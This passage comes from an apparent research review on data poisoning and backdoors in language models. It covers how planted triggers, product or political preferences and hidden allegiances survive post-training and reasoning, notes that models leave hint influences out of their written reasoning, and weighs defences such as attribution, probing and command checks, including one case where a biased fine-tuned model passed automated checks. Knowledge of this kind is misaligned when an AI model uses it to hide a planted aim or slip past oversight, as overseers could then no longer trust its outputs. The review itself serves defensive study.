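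Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the backdoor hardly showed before post-training, so their figures can't fully separate retention from how well each model first learned the association.

The two studies' results probably differ because the clean training examples never contained the trigger. The results suggest that larger models retain a triggered backdoor better than smaller ones do, but retain a general preference less well. An allegiance that appears only when its principal has something to gain could follow either pattern. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether a behaviour that isn't a fixed string would last as long.

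An inference drawn from scattered facts may not last. When Sobotka and colleagues stopped adding facts about their invented entities, ordinary pretraining removed both the facts and the inference within a few hundred steps. They tested this in models with 160 million and 1 billion weights, so it isn't known whether a much larger model would retain them for longer.

### Whether reasoning would undo a preference

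Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect a planted error. The model trained on false links between maths problems sometimes corrected itself. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* connects this to reports that models that use more computation for reasoning are better at resisting malicious instructions in their prompts.

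A preference is harder to correct through reasoning. A model can work out that two maths problems are different, but it can't disprove by calculation that Citroën is better than Renault on rough roads. While reasoning, a biased model might recall more of Citroën's strengths and give them more weight, without making a factual mistake. Recommendations for the invented chemistry textbook, for example, held steady when the model reasoned for longer.

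Training a model to reason may still weaken a disposition, as it seemed to in one study of documents about AI behaviour. The training could do this by changing the model's habits, even if the model never found a mistake through reasoning.

Written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what influenced an answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers put problematic hints in prompts. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left it out of its written reasoning 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 81% of the time. A model could likewise fail to mention a planted preference.

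Reasoning could even help the attacker if the model has a full allegiance, because acting on one requires recognising opportunities and judging risks. Researchers could test the simpler case of a preference by giving a model a preference for one of two invented carmakers, then showing it specifications that clearly favour the other. If the model recommends the better car more often when it reasons, reasoning can overcome a preference, at least when the evidence is in the prompt.

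### The defender's tools

The ability to infer hidden information from scattered evidence also helps a reviewer. In early tests for *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5 when the documents were in the prompt. A stronger model should therefore be better at working out what thirty fragments have in common once a defender has gathered them, but that doesn't solve the separate problem of finding them among billions of documents.

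Tracing a behaviour back to the documents that caused it takes more compute as models grow. If the time rises in proportion to the number of weights, the scoring that took Dai and colleagues 190 hours would take 190,000 hours for a model 1,000 times as large, with 67 billion weights, or about eight days on 1,000 chips. Scoring a full pretraining corpus would take longer still, because it is thousands of times larger than theirs.

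A defender could save money by training a small trial model on suspicious data. But if only large models learn from rare and complex evidence, the small model could show no sign of a hidden persona or allegiance that the full-sized model would learn from the same data. A clean result is more reassuring when the trial model is close in size to the one the developer plans to release.

Examining a model's internal representations may reveal what it has inferred. Sobotka and colleagues grouped their eight entities by how similar these representations were, and recovered the whole family tree in the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. A defender could look for unexpected groupings of companies or politicians in the same way. However, the researchers already knew which eight names to examine, and their method assumed the shape of the tree.

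Tests of finished models are best at catching obvious harm. OpenAI's automated checks blocked GPT-4o after Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests. The same checks allowed a GPT-4o model that scored near the maximum for bias against Biden, although they blocked the smaller GPT-4o mini trained on the same answers.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. This could work for a model of any size, but it is much better suited to catching dangerous commands than slanted advice, because a single recommendation of one company's product is normal. Defenders can use better models to read documents more accurately, but attribution and trial training take more compute on those models. No study has measured whether defenders gain or lose overall as models grow.

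### How far the tested models are from the frontier

Experiments on "scale" have changed different things along with the size of the model.

| Experiment | Largest model | Poison for larger models | Clean text for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | 13 billion weights, pretrained | Same number of documents | More |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion, pretrained | Same | Same |
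| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion, pretrained | More | More |
| Sobotka and colleagues | 7 billion, pretraining continued | Same | Same within each family |
| Bowen and colleagues | 72 billion, fine-tuned | Same | Same |

Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their leading models as of late 2026, but Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. For comparison, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an older open model released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1,800 times as much computation as the largest model in the gibberish experiment. The fine-tuning experiments used models much closer to the frontier, but they don't show what happens to rare documents in pretraining.

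Extending the upward trends could exaggerate the danger. The agents' backdoor grew stronger with model size, but the amount of clean text stayed fixed, with poison making up 0.1% of it, or about 100 million tokens. The same share of 15 trillion tokens would require 15 billion poisoned tokens, far more than an outsider could expect to plant. Leading models also go through much more post-training than these agents did, and often a midtraining stage that Hu and colleagues didn't test.

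Extending the downward trends to larger models could make the attack look too weak. The decline in the company preference was measured in five small models with one tuning recipe, and a different recipe might preserve more of the preference. Larger models couldn't use their greater knowledge on the family tree, because it was invented. Tests on small models also can't show how a capable model would act on an allegiance, because small models can't plan well enough to serve one.

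Even the same trend can favour different models at different shares of poison. The power law in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* gives the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text as roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the share of poison. Both *C* and *a* rose with model size. Suppose *C* and *a* are both 1 for a small model, and 4 and 1.5 for a large one, values chosen only for illustration. At a share of 25%, the large model suffers twice as much damage, 50% compared with 25%. At 1%, it suffers less than half as much, 0.4% compared with 1%. The formula describes general damage rather than a hidden aim, but a targeted poison could show a similar reversal, and tests at high shares would miss it.
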